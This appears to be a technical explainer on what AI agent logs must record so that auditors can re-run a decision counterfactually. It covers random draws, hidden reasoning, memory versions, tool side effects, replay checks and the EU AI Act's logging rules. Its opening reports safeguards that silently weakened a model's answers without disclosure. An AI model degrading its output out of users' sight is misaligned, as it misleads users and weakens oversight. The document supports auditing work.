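Users can't record a change that a company doesn't disclose. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Claude Fable 5's safeguards silently weakened its answers to some requests for two days after its launch in June 2026. Anthropic then replaced this behavior with a visible switch to another model.

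**Hidden reasoning.** OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an option that returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form. A user can send it back in a later request to restore the model's context, but cannot read or edit it. Anthropic provides summaries, and its classifiers may block a request to write out the full reasoning. An outside analyst therefore cannot replace one sentence of the reasoning, as Macar and colleagues did with open models. Some Claude models also cannot read the stored reasoning of others, and the service then removes it, so a re-run with a different model may start with less context than the original run had.

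### Re-running without the original draws

Shah recommends recording the output of every model call, because a hosted model may not produce it again. The analyst needs only these outputs to restore the agent's exact history up to the changed decision, whatever random draws or batch sizes produced it.

After the change, the model receives text it did not receive in the original run, so the log contains no output for that text. The analyst can only draw a new response, which makes this a fresh-noise re-run.

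The analyst can still keep some of the original conditions. If a later call has exactly the same input as in the original run, its recorded output still applies, as can happen when a second agent works on a separate file and never receives the result of the changed decision. The analyst can also reuse the draws made by their own software, such as solver seeds and simulated tool failures, and redraw only the model's responses.

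For a failed run, Tian and Pearl's bounds are narrow if the original action almost always fails or the alternative almost always succeeds, so the missing draws matter little. The bounds are wide if both actions succeed about half the time.

### Reproducing a solver run

An agent such as GRAFT-ATHENA also runs numerical solvers, usually on hardware that its operators control. Solvers also sum long lists of numbers, so they have the same rounding problem as language models, and it is sometimes worse.

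Many parallel programs use atomic adds, in which each processor core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Thinking Machines Lab explains that the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, so the same program can give different results with the same input and seed. Language models rarely need atomic adds to generate text. They are more common in code that adds many values to shared positions in an array, as a finite-element solver does when neighbouring parts of the mesh contribute to the same point. Some libraries offer a slower alternative with a fixed order. If a solver did not use one, the seed is not enough to reproduce the run exactly.

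Even if a solver adds numbers in a fixed order, its result may depend on how many processors share the work, because each processor first adds up its own part of the data. The log should therefore include the number of processors and how the solver divided the mesh among them.

Processor types and software versions can also change results. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a calculation can repeat exactly on one system but give a different value on another GPU or with another version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to reproduce six tables of results from another project, two did not match under an unsupported version of the programming language's interpreter. All six matched exactly when they used a supported version.

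A solver that trains a neural network also depends on the order of its training data. Training updates the network's weights after each group of examples, so a different order leads to different weights. The shuffling seed recovers the order only if the data set and the shuffling code are unchanged. Otherwise the log has to contain the order itself.

These details often affect only the last few digits of a result. In the Burgers study, using more waves reduced the error more than a hundredfold, and rounding would not change that conclusion. These details matter more when a small difference can decide whether a run succeeds. In the Apollo simulation, an ordinary solver may crash if the pressure at a single point falls below zero, and a pressure that stays just above zero on one machine might fall below it on another.

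If the original machine is no longer available, the analyst can run the alternative solver on different types and numbers of processors. If the solver crashes every time, the missing details probably don't matter. If it crashes only sometimes, the answer depends on conditions that the log should have recorded.

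## Recording proposal state, code edits and the outside world

Even a log of every random draw and hardware detail may not be enough to re-run an agent from a changed decision, because the agent also relies on its memory, on code it has already written, and on databases and services that other people change. Developers can't record everything, so they need a test for what a log must contain.

### A test for what to record

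The test follows from Pearl's recipe. Prediction computes everything that depends on the changed decision, so abduction has to supply the rest. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* illustrates this with a "twin network", a diagram in which one copy of the model for the factual run and one for the counterfactual run share the same background variables. A log must therefore contain a variable if all three of these conditions hold:

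- It affects something that happens after the changed decision.
- It is not itself a consequence of that decision.
- Nobody can recompute it from other records.

In the Apollo simulation, the capsule's dimensions affect everything after the choice of solver but don't depend on that choice, so the log must contain them. The grid depends on the solver, so a run with a different solver may need a new grid. The log can omit the similarity between the Apollo problem and an earlier one, because anyone can recompute it from the two descriptions.

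The result of the test depends on which decision the analyst wants to change. If the agent made that decision after building the grid, as with when to stop the simulation, the grid is not a consequence of it and carries over unchanged. To support questions about any decision, a log must therefore preserve the state before each one.

Consequences are still useful as evidence of the conditions that produced them. If the original solver crashed because the machine was short of memory, the crash is part of the original run only, but the changed run may have the same memory shortage.

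### What the proposer knew

GRAFT-ATHENA stores the problem, method, observables and reward for each attempt. According to Toscano and colleagues, the proposing agent receives more than this at each level of its tree of choices: the available options with their current probabilities, the hints attached to each option, and a description of the problem. The agent follows the probabilities by default and departs from them when a hint is more informative.

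The agent's choice of solver in the Apollo run depended on such a hint, which recommended the technique the agent used and warned against the standard one. The stored method shows the agent's choice but not the hint.

| What the proposer used | Is it in the stored tuple? | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities compiled from memory | No | Versions of the memory, the tree and its rules |
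| Similar past problems | No | The version of the memory, from which anyone can find them again |
| Failed attempts on this problem | Yes, as separate tuples | The trial and position of each attempt |
| Hints | No | The version of the hints |
| The critic's rejections | No | Each rejected draft and the critic's reasons |

Forcing a different branch overrides the probabilities at that decision, but the agent still uses the stored probabilities for its later choices. The system compiles them when a new problem arrives and keeps them fixed until it has finished with that problem. Each similar past problem gets a weight

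w = (r / 100) / (1 + e^(−7(s − 0.55)))

where s is its similarity to the new problem and r is the reward its method earned. If every neighbour faced a given choice and earned a positive reward, an option's new probability is the total weight of the neighbours that used it, divided by the number of neighbours, plus an equal share of the remaining probability.

Suppose the system uses only the three problems nearest to the Burgers equation, with similarities of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.44, and each earned a reward of 100. Their weights are then 0.59, 0.33 and 0.32. Suppose also that a later choice is between optimizers P and Q, and the nearest of the three used P while the other two used Q. The probability of Q is (0.33 + 0.32)/3 + 0.59/2, or about 0.51.

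The agent picks Q, the run earns a reward of 100, and the system adds the run to its memory. If an investigator later recompiles the probabilities from the current memory, the run is its own nearest neighbour, with a similarity of 1 and a weight of 0.96. It pushes out the neighbour with similarity 0.44, and the probability of Q becomes 0.62. If the run had earned a reward of 0, it would still push out that neighbour, but its weight would be 0 and the probability of Q would fall to 0.44. Either way, the investigator would be using the run's outcome to reconstruct what the agent knew before the run.

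The memory also affects the score. Toscano and colleagues score each run against what the system expects from similar past problems, so the same numerical error may receive a different reward after the memory has grown. An investigator therefore also has to use the old memory when scoring the changed run.

If a memory only grows and its entries are in order, the log needs only the number of entries at the start of the run to identify its version. The tree and the hints need proper version numbers because agents edit them. After a successful run, the advising agents attach new hints to the options it used, and the system can add new branches to the tree. A re-run with the current tree could therefore give the agent advice and options that it did not have in the original run.

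The log needs both the full text of every prompt and the versions of the stores from which the system built the prompts. The prompts contain exactly what the model received, including anything the developers forgot to list, and they are the best record of the run up to the decision. Saving only the prompts would be simpler, but they cover only the branch that the agent took. A forced branch can open choices that never came up in the original run, and no saved prompt contains the probabilities or hints for those choices.

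The list of failed attempts may include some made after the decision being changed. While it works on a problem, GRAFT-ATHENA keeps a short history so that it does not try the same configuration twice. When it finishes, it moves the entries into long-term memory and clears the history. If an analyst changes the third of five attempts, the changed run should start with only attempts 1 and 2 in its history. If attempts 4 and 5 are also included, the agent will avoid configurations it has not yet tried. Long-term memory keeps the tuples for all five attempts but not their order, so the log has to record it.

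The critic's rejections affect a re-run only if later agents can read the rejected drafts or the critic's comments. Analysts also need the rejections to calculate how likely the agent was to make each choice. Suppose the proposer picks P with probability 0.7 and Q with probability 0.3, and the critic rejects half of the proposals for P and none of those for Q. After each rejection, the proposer draws again from the same probabilities. The probability that the final choice is P is then 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or about 54%. An analyst who reweights runs using 70% will get the wrong averages.

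For the Apollo run, Toscano and colleagues archived much more than the tuple, including the planning documents, the code, the grid and a log of the reasoning at each level of the tree. The log shows, for example, that the proposer included adaptive refinement in its preliminary selection, then removed it because its earlier choice had ruled it out. Much of the proposal state is therefore on disk.

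### Code edits and a bug

Edits that carry out a choice are consequences of that choice, although Toscano and colleagues list the implementation edits as exogenous. In the equation Sₙ₊₁ = I(Aₙ, Sₙ, U₂), changing the method Aₙ changes the new code Sₙ₊₁, even if the earlier code Sₙ and the coding agents' randomness U₂ stay the same, so the agents have to write the code again. In the Apollo run, they wrote code that enforces lower limits on pressure and density, and nobody can reuse that code to find out how a solver without them would have performed.

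The original edits are still worth keeping, since they are evidence about U₂ and an analyst can use them to check an unchanged re-run. To run a different branch, the analyst needs:

- the code as it was just before the decision;
- everything the coding agents received, including specifications, templates and documentation;
- the coding agents' random draws;
- any edits by people or other programs, with their times and authors.

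Templates are easy to overlook. In the Burgers study, the coding agent adapted a template for a related equation. If someone has since improved that template, a re-run may avoid a mistake that the original agent would have made with any method.

When the change to a decision is small, an analyst can reuse most of the original code. To go from 48 to 96 waves, the coding agent changed the number of waves, the number of grid points and the sizes of a few arrays. To estimate how the first run would have gone with 96 waves, an analyst can make the same changes to that run's code. This is a reasonable approximation because there is little reason to think the agent would have written the rest differently.

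The Burgers study also nearly had a serious bug. The first derivation of the wave-based method had the wrong sign in the viscosity term, so waves would have grown instead of fading. A reviewing agent caught the error before anyone ran the code. Suppose the derivation had been correct, but the coding agents had made the same sign error in the program and the run had failed. Would the method or the bug have been to blame?

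An investigator can start by correcting the sign and rerunning the program with everything else unchanged. If the program still fails, the bug made no difference to the outcome. If it succeeds, the method works when the code is correct, and the remaining question is whether a different method would have avoided the failure.

Suppose the coding agents make such an error in 10% of attempts at the wave-based method and 2% of attempts at the alternative, that errors in separate attempts are independent, and that correct code always works. The run would then have succeeded with probability 98% if the agents had used the alternative, and 90% if they had written new code for the same method. Only 8 percentage points of the improvement come from the change of method, and the rest comes from a second chance to write the code, so the 98% figure alone would exaggerate how much the choice of method contributed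 to the failure.

This calculation applies only if the coding agents introduced the error while implementing the chosen method. The same faulty line could have other origins:

| Origin of the error | Consequence of the choice? | Result with the alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agents wrote it for the chosen method | Yes | Succeeds with probability 98% |
| A file that both methods use already contained it | No | Fails |
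| A colleague added it to a shared file during the run, for unrelated reasons | No | Fails |

The final program may be identical in all three cases, so an analyst whose log contains only that program cannot tell a 98% chance of success from certain failure. The analyst can find the error that was already there in a copy of the code from before the decision, and the colleague's error in a history of edits that names who made each one. The reason for an edit also matters, because if the colleague edited the shared file to make the chosen method work, that edit is a consequence of the choice and the analyst should leave it out of the changed run.

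Errors from earlier material get into a run. The reviewers in the Burgers study also found that a table of recommended settings was still based on an outdated viscosity. Such a mistake can mislead the agents whichever method they choose.

### Recorded, resampled and hidden state

Agents also use search engines, databases and other companies' services. Chen and colleagues give a condition for re-running a team of agents from its trace alone. They say that "the trace is the state" at a decision point if, for every message a that one might substitute there,

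L(later messages, reward | do(message = a), trace so far) = L(later messages, reward | do(message = a), complete state)

where L stands for the probability distribution. In other words, someone who has the trace can predict the rest of the run as well as someone who knows everything about the system.

The condition holds by design in their own experiments, where each agent reads only the task, earlier messages and fixed templates. For other systems, they distinguish three cases, which we can illustrate with an agent that books flights:

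- **Recorded:** The trace contains every variable that matters, and the analyst can restore it. An example is a saved copy of the fares that the agent searched.
- **Resampled:** A component is random, and the analyst draws it again from the correct distribution. An example is a booking service that fails in 5% of calls.
- **Hidden:** Something affects the rest of the run, but the analyst can neither restore it nor draw it again correctly. An example is the number of seats left on a flight if the airline keeps that number secret.

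Chen and colleagues treat a system as hidden unless someone can show it belongs to one of the other two cases. This is a sensible default because a re-run with hidden state usually produces a plausible result and no error message.

Resampling is enough to estimate averages, but may not be enough to answer a question about one run. Suppose the booking service was down all afternoon, and the agent's attempt to book a cheap flight failed. An attempt to book another flight that afternoon would certainly have failed too, but an analyst who resampled the service's state at its usual failure rate would estimate a 95% chance of success.

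The distribution also has to be conditional on the trace so far. If a call had already failed earlier that afternoon, an outage was more likely than usual, so a 5% failure rate is too low even for estimating an average.

### Databases, clocks and other people

Developers often log what each tool returned, but after the changed decision the agent may send a query it never sent in the original run. A saved list of flights to Rome contains no information about flights to Milan. To answer the new query, the analyst needs the contents of the database or a way to restore them.

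The time of each reading matters because the contents change. Suppose a fare was €300 at 10:00 and €350 at 14:00. The agent waited for its user's approval and paid €350. If it had booked immediately, it would have paid €300, and the log contains that price because the agent had already looked it up. But if a different decision would have brought the agent to the booking page at noon, the two recorded prices do not determine what the fare would have been. A database that stores every price change and its time would show the noon fare.

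A complete history of the database includes the agent's own changes. Those made after the decision may be consequences of it, so the analyst has to remove them and keep the changes that other people made independently. As with edits to shared code, this requires a record of who made each change. Separating the changes is harder when people react to the agent. If the agent bought the last seat on a flight and another customer then chose a later flight, that customer's booking is a consequence of the agent's purchase.

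*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for agents that act on someone's behalf, such as a travel agent that makes purchases. The record includes a snapshot of the initial state of the world, the versions of the policies and permissions in force, and the sequence of actions, observations and human decisions. The paper's travel and industrial cases are designs for experiments, so they don't yet show how well such records work in practice.

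Wang and colleagues record what an agent tried to do separately from what happened. Suppose an agent pays for a ticket, the connection fails before the seller replies, and the agent pays again. Whether the user would have had a ticket without the second payment depends on whether the seller received the first. If it did, the user would have had one ticket and now has two; if not, the user would have had none. The agent's log contains a connection error in both cases, so only the seller's records can settle the question. Wang and colleagues want the record to preserve this uncertainty rather than replace it with the agent's account of what happened.

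Under the permission rules, a user who withdraws the agent's permission prevents new purchases but does not undo one that the seller has already accepted. To find out what would have happened if the user had withdrawn permission at noon, the analyst needs to know when the seller accepted the purchase as well as when the agent requested it.

Human decisions are also part of the run. Toscano and colleagues describe a study of fluid flow in a mouse's brain in which the agent had measurements from only one thin slice. It offered the user three ways to deal with the gap: (A) keep the plan and check the results more carefully, (B) add an assumption that the flow varies smoothly, or (C) discard the earliest part of the data. The user answered "lets do B". If the analyst changes a decision that does not affect this question, the recorded answer still applies. If the change would have led the agent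 to offer different options, "B" might mean something else, and the log doesn't record what the user would have said. Wang and colleagues warn against using recorded human decisions to infer answers to questions nobody asked.

Some actions cannot be repeated safely. Re-running an agent from a point before it pays a supplier or sends an email may repeat the payment or email. The analyst can connect the agent to a simulation of the service instead, but then the answer depends on how closely the simulation matches the real service. Mahale notes that Shah's replay method works with simulated tools and does not cover real tools and their side effects. Wang and colleagues ask testers who replace a real service with a simulation to state how this changes the meaning of the test. For a counterfactual, the statement should cover at least the simulated responses that had no matching call in the original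 run.

### A complete snapshot of a physical world

When an agent acts in a simulator, the record can include the complete state of the outside world. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduces Interphyre, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles in which an agent places a red ball in a scene and the simulator computes what happens. The software can save a snapshot at any moment, restore it several times and change one thing in each copy. With a fixed seed, the simulation is deterministic, so an unchanged copy continues exactly as the original did.

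The snapshot has to include state that the screen doesn't show. Chandra and colleagues save the position and velocity of every object, the material properties, the solver settings, the contacts between objects, and timers that measure how long each contact has lasted. The timers matter because many puzzles count as solved only after two objects have touched for long enough. Suppose a puzzle requires a ball to touch another object for three seconds, and an analyst saves the state after two. The ball stays in place for two more seconds and then rolls away, so the original run has four seconds of contact and the puzzle is solved. If the snapshot leaves out the timer, the restored run counts only the last two seconds and fails, although every object moves exactly as before.

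Chandra and colleagues demonstrate the method on a puzzle in which a red ball lands on a catapult and launches a green ball towards a basket. They compare layout 8, where the green ball bounces off a black ball and into the basket, with layout 5, where it flies straight in. They save the state when the red ball hits the catapult, continue for 30 time steps until the green ball is in the air, and then either leave the scene alone, remove the black ball or make the red ball smaller.

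| Change | Layout 8 (bounces off the black ball) | Layout 5 (flies straight in) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Remove the black ball | Fails | Succeeds |
| Shrink the red ball | Succeeds | Fails |

Removing the black ball makes the puzzle fail only when the solution uses the bounce. The other failure is harder to explain. Chandra and colleagues attribute it to a change in the launch, but in their protocol the green ball has already left the catapult when the red ball shrinks, so a later collision may be involved. The counterfactual result does not depend on the explanation, because the two copies were identical until the change.

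If the log contained only the puzzle's name and its outcome, the two runs would look the same. Averaging over them would suggest that removing the black ball causes failure half the time, which is wrong for each run. With the snapshots, an investigator can tell that the black ball was necessary in layout 8 and irrelevant in layout 5.

No language model acts after the branch point in this demonstration, so a snapshot of the physics is enough. If an agent were still making decisions, such as where to place more balls, the snapshot would also need the agent's transcript, memory version and position in the random stream, all captured at the same moment as the physics. If the analyst restores the physics from before a collision and the transcript from after it, the agent's transcript will include a collision that has not yet happened in the simulation.

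## Which log answers which question, how to check it, and what the law asks

A complete snapshot, like those Interphyre saves, can support almost any question about a run, but many questions need much less. The necessary records depend on whether the question concerns one run or runs in general, and on how much of the run the answer involves.

| Question | Records needed | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
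| What usually follows this choice? | The circumstances, choice and outcome of many runs | Count the outcomes |
| What would follow if we imposed it? | Runs with randomised choices, or the causes and probability of each choice, or a state that analysts can restore | Compare the runs, reweight them, or re-run with fresh noise |
| What would have happened in this run? | The state just before the decision, the later random draws, and the outside conditions the changed run would meet | Change the decision and re-run with the same noise |
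| Would the agent have chosen otherwise had it seen a different input? | The agent's full input, the exact model and settings, and the random draws behind the choice | Edit the input and repeat that one decision |
| Which step made the difference? | Everything needed to re-run from any step, all the original actions, and the rule that determined the outcome | Change each step in turn |

In the refund example, the agent may refuse only the weakest claims. If so, a list of past requests could show that customers rarely complain about refusals, even if they wouldn't accept more of them.

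The question about a different input needs no records from after the decision, because later events don't affect the answer. The analyst can delete the hidden instruction from the agent's input and have the agent decide again. Without the original random draws, repeated attempts show only how often the agent makes a given decision, but a large enough change in that rate can answer the question, as it did when CHIVE's investigator renamed the parameters max and min.

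If the records don't settle a question, the analyst can still report a range. The TRACE format of Chang and Chang has fields for bounds and for missing evidence. An entry could record that method B would have succeeded with a probability between 71% and 100%, and that the solver's seed is missing. The format also comes with a rule that an agent may not save a memory or carry out a plan until such an entry exists. Chang and Chang have not yet tested whether this improves decisions.

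### Four levels and twelve requirements

Mahale has written a specification for companies whose agents make regulated decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. It defines levels, each of which includes the ones below it. At level 0, a company has general technical documentation and whatever events it chose to log. At level 1, an auditor can reconstruct the steps behind a decision in the right order. At level 2, the auditor can change one step and re-run the rest with the original randomness. At level 3, the company has complete evidence and keeps it long enough for someone to contest the conclusion.

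| Level | What the company must record or arrange | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1. An identifier for the run, the order of its steps, and whose output each step used | Small |
| 1 | 2. The type of each step, such as a model call, tool call or memory read | Small |
| 1 | 3. The inputs and outputs of every step | Grows with the amount of data |
| 1 | 4. The rule that produced the final decision, which must not call a model | Small |
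| 2 | 5. The key behind every random draw | None if part of the original design |
| 2 | 6. The probabilities from which the model drew each token, or a sufficient summary | Large |
| 2 | 7. The model version, number format, software, processor and batch-invariance setting | Small |
| 2 | 8. Whether each tool can safely run again | Small |
| 2 | 9. The outside data each tool read, and when | Grows with the amount of data |
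| 3 | 10. Storage of the run's record for as long as the technical documentation | A policy decision |
| 3 | 11. One company responsible for the whole record, or a shared identifier and a list of who holds each part | Needs agreement between companies |
| 3 | 12. Effects with their signs, and how often a ratio of effects was undefined | Small |

Requirements 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 12 add little work because they change what a company records but hardly change how much it records. Requirement 4 would still exclude some agents. GRAFT-ATHENA fails it because language models judge part of the reward, and their randomness would mix with the effect of the changed decision. An analyst could avoid this by using the running time or the numerical error as the outcome.

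For requirement 8, Mahale sorts tools into four classes. A pure tool, such as a calculator, changes nothing. An idempotent tool, such as one that sets a delivery address, has the same result however often it runs. Tools in the third class have effects that someone can reverse, such as reserving a seat. Those in the fourth have effects that make a repeat unsafe, such as sending an email. A re-run must block calls to the unsafe tools, and the record must include the blocked calls.

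The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most because level 2 preserves the original random draws, so an auditor can answer questions about the particular run. At level 1, an auditor may be able to restore the history up to a decision and try another action, but only with fresh noise. That noise can make a step with no influence look decisive, as in Mahale's four-step chain.

A company should therefore adopt requirement 5 first. It can buy more storage later, but it cannot recover draws that came from an unrecorded position in a shared random stream. The outside data in requirement 9 can be just as hard to recover if someone overwrites the database.

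Token probabilities take a lot of storage because the model computes one for every token in its vocabulary each time it writes a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, each written token needs 200 kilobytes. A run of 50,000 tokens would need 10 gigabytes for the probabilities and only about 200 kilobytes for the text. If the sampler only chooses among the 20 most likely tokens, saving those tokens and their probabilities is enough and takes about 6 megabytes.

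Mahale wants the probabilities saved for maximal coupling, but accepts that analysts could still make less precise estimates without them. A company can avoid most of the expense by using Gumbel-max with keyed draws, since the analyst then needs only the keys and the new probabilities. If the original model still runs exactly as before, the analyst can also recompute the old probabilities from the text. Saved probabilities are most useful when the log has no keys and the analyst must infer the noise.

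Few measurements exist of the overhead of the other requirements. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe restoring a saved sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent works, as "now cheap". They cite DeltaBox, a 2026 system that saves and restores sandboxes in milliseconds. This evidence covers speed, not the cost of storing saved states for years.

No provider has yet tried to meet the specification, and Mahale's cost estimates come from reasoning rather than measurement. A company that rents its model would need the provider's help to meet requirements 5 to 7.

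Even a record that meets all twelve requirements may be insufficient, because requirement 9 covers only the data that tools read in the original run. A changed run may need other data from the same database, as in the example of the flights to Milan.

### Checking that a re-run reproduces the run

A log can look complete and still fail to reproduce the run, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that causal claims about an agent's history come with a "replay certificate". The certificate reports the measured rate at which restored, unedited runs match a reference run. The researcher must choose the acceptable rate in advance, and the kind of match required depends on the claim.

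A claim about one run needs exact replay. The analyst restores the state and the position in the random stream, changes nothing, and lets the run continue. Every action and result should then match those in the live run. If the run is already over, the analyst compares the replay with its log.

For a claim about averages, restored runs need to match the live system only in distribution. With new random draws, they should produce each outcome about as often as the live system would, within a margin the analyst sets beforehand. A run has only one live continuation, so the analyst has to create more reference runs, for example by repeating all the earlier steps in a new process.

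This second kind of check can require many runs, because finding no difference between two small samples does not show that the replay is accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 reference runs succeed and 58 of 100 restored runs do. The 95% interval for the difference extends from about −12 to +16 percentage points, so the true success rate of restored runs could still be much lower. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 740 runs of each kind.

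The reference run is needed even if several copies restored from the same snapshot agree with each other. If the snapshot is incomplete, every copy lacks the same information, so the copies can agree on the wrong result, as they did in the snapshot experiment.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found another silent failure in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps for testing agents. When they replaced the apps' database files with saved copies, the program kept using the data already in its memory without giving an error message. They detected the problem using a digital fingerprint of the restored database. After they reset the stored connections, all 25 restored copies in five short tests gave matching results.

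A fingerprint can be used to check a rebuilt state only if it covers that state. Min and colleagues (2026) reran recorded code to rebuild AppWorld states at 590 points where an agent's history had been shortened. Their fingerprint covered the task and the code but not the resulting state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that identical code can produce different states, and that nobody measured whether the rebuilt states matched the originals.

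The check also needs testing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made 45 small changes to saved states, such as dropping the last message, and comparing fingerprints detected all of them. However, this comparison cannot reveal data that the snapshot never included.

Passing the check does not prove that the saved state is complete either, because an unedited replay uses only the parts of the state that the original run used. If method A never contacts the licence server, a perfect replay of A doesn't show whether the server is in the right state for method B. One remedy is to restore the state in two independent ways, once from the snapshot and once by repeating the earlier steps, and then switch to method B in both. If the results differ under the same random draws, at least one of the restored states is wrong.

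Mahale adds that an analyst should not report an effect smaller than the differences between unchanged re-runs. For example, if 8% of unchanged re-runs end differently from the original, an apparent effect of 5 percentage points may come from imperfect replay.

Few researchers have made such measurements. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model agents classify 41 papers on agent failures. One agent found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three. These counts are rough because both agents read summaries instead of the papers. None of the methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss in detail, including DoVer, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay, comes with a measured rate of agreement for its replays.

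Exact replay may be impossible for a hosted model. Claims about averages can still pass the distributional check, as long as the company has not changed the model in the meantime.

### What current tools record

Many developers already collect traces to monitor speed, errors and spending. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, divides a program's work into "spans", each describing one operation. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of OpenTelemetry, defines the fields for a call to a language model. The table compares these fields, as of April 2026, with the information needed for a re-run.

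| Information | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Name of the model that answered | Recommended |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Recommended |
| Random seed | Required only if the request includes one |
| Full prompt and response | Optional, off unless someone turns it on |
| Descriptions of the available tools | Optional, and not recommended as a default |
| Token probabilities | No field |
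| Position in the random stream | No field |
| Processor type and batch invariance | No field |

A trace that follows the recommendations may therefore contain the model's name, settings and token count, but neither the prompt nor the answer. Mahale believes most monitoring tools already reach level 1, but with these conventions that is true only if developers have turned on content recording. Leaving it off by default is reasonable because prompts often contain personal information and tool descriptions can be long.

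The conventions are still changing. According to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the project has moved them to a separate repository, where the fields may differ. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which cover agent operations, also had the status "Development". In the meantime, developers can add their own fields, including keys for random draws and versions of the agent's memory.

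*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording and explaining what agents do. It distinguishes a run's execution provenance, a graph of its steps and their dependencies, from the evidence that supports its conclusions. The two can differ. For example, a false statement in an agent's memory that a customer is a fraudster may cause the agent to refuse a refund without justifying the refusal. Neither record is enough to answer a counterfactual question, because the agent might have refused even without the statement.

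Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests a complete record, from the agent's sources through its steps to its conclusions, and few systems that report protecting traces against later changes. Such protection matters when a company keeps the only evidence about its own agent. Mahale's requirement 3 lets a company store a hash of each input and output, so that an auditor can detect any later change to the content. The company must still keep the content, because nobody can re-run an agent from hashes. A hash also cannot show that an entry was accurate when the company made it.

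We also don't know whether the signals in today's traces help people find the decisive step. Mahale has designed an experiment that would rank steps by duration, number of output tokens and whether they were the final action, then compare these rankings with the effects measured by re-running. Mahale predicts poor agreement, but had no access to a live regulated system and has not run the experiment.

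### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains record-keeping duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying risks and substantial modifications of the system;
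- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release;
- monitoring by the organisation that uses the system.

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so it specifies none for a loan agent. The biometric logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the results.

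*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in standards and in setting up national authorities.

Mahale argues that a company could fulfil all three purposes of Article 12 and still be unable to tell which retrieval, tool call or model step determined a contested decision. Three other articles make this gap more important:

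- Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and only so far as the logs are under their control. Technical documentation must remain available for ten years.
- Article 73(6) requires a provider to investigate after reporting a serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Re-running a separate copy would leave the original intact.
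- Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

According to Mahale, Articles 73(6) and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026, so people can request explanations and providers must investigate incidents. For about the first 16 months, however, Article 12 does not require anyone to produce the logs.

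That may overstate what the two articles can achieve before December 2027. The 2026 regulation also postponed most of the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is uncertain which systems the two articles already cover. The amended Article 111(2) adds to this uncertainty. It applies the Act to high-risk systems released before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. This could exempt an existing loan agent from the logging duty even after 2027.

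The missing log contents may also not be an oversight. The three purposes of Article 12 concern the behaviour of a whole system, and a company can often detect a dangerous pattern without explaining any single case. Article 86 likewise doesn't require an account of how the system produced its output, as Mahale acknowledges. But Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and an authority could perhaps interpret this as requiring more detail for agents that take many steps.

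Requirements for the step-by-step records that the Act leaves out may also come from a technical standard. The European Commission's request for a logging standard defines what the logs must contain only by referring back to Article 12. But the European standards bodies have drafted one, prEN 18229-1, and held a public enquiry on it until 20 August 2026. Mahale could not examine the draft, which is not public.

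Longer and more detailed logs also conflict with data protection. EU law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The 2026 regulation states that the AI Act does not affect these rules. Keeping complete prompts from loan applicants for ten years would be hard to justify merely because someone might ask a counterfactual question. Mahale recognises that the proposed retention period raises this problem but does not analyse it.

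A company could reduce the conflict by keeping random-draw keys, software versions and hashes for many years, and full prompts only until the time for complaints has passed. It could keep the complete record of any decision that someone has contested. The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order operators it supervises to keep data the Office needs to assess compliance. Such an order can stop a company from deleting a useful record, but it cannot recover random draws or database contents that the company never saved.
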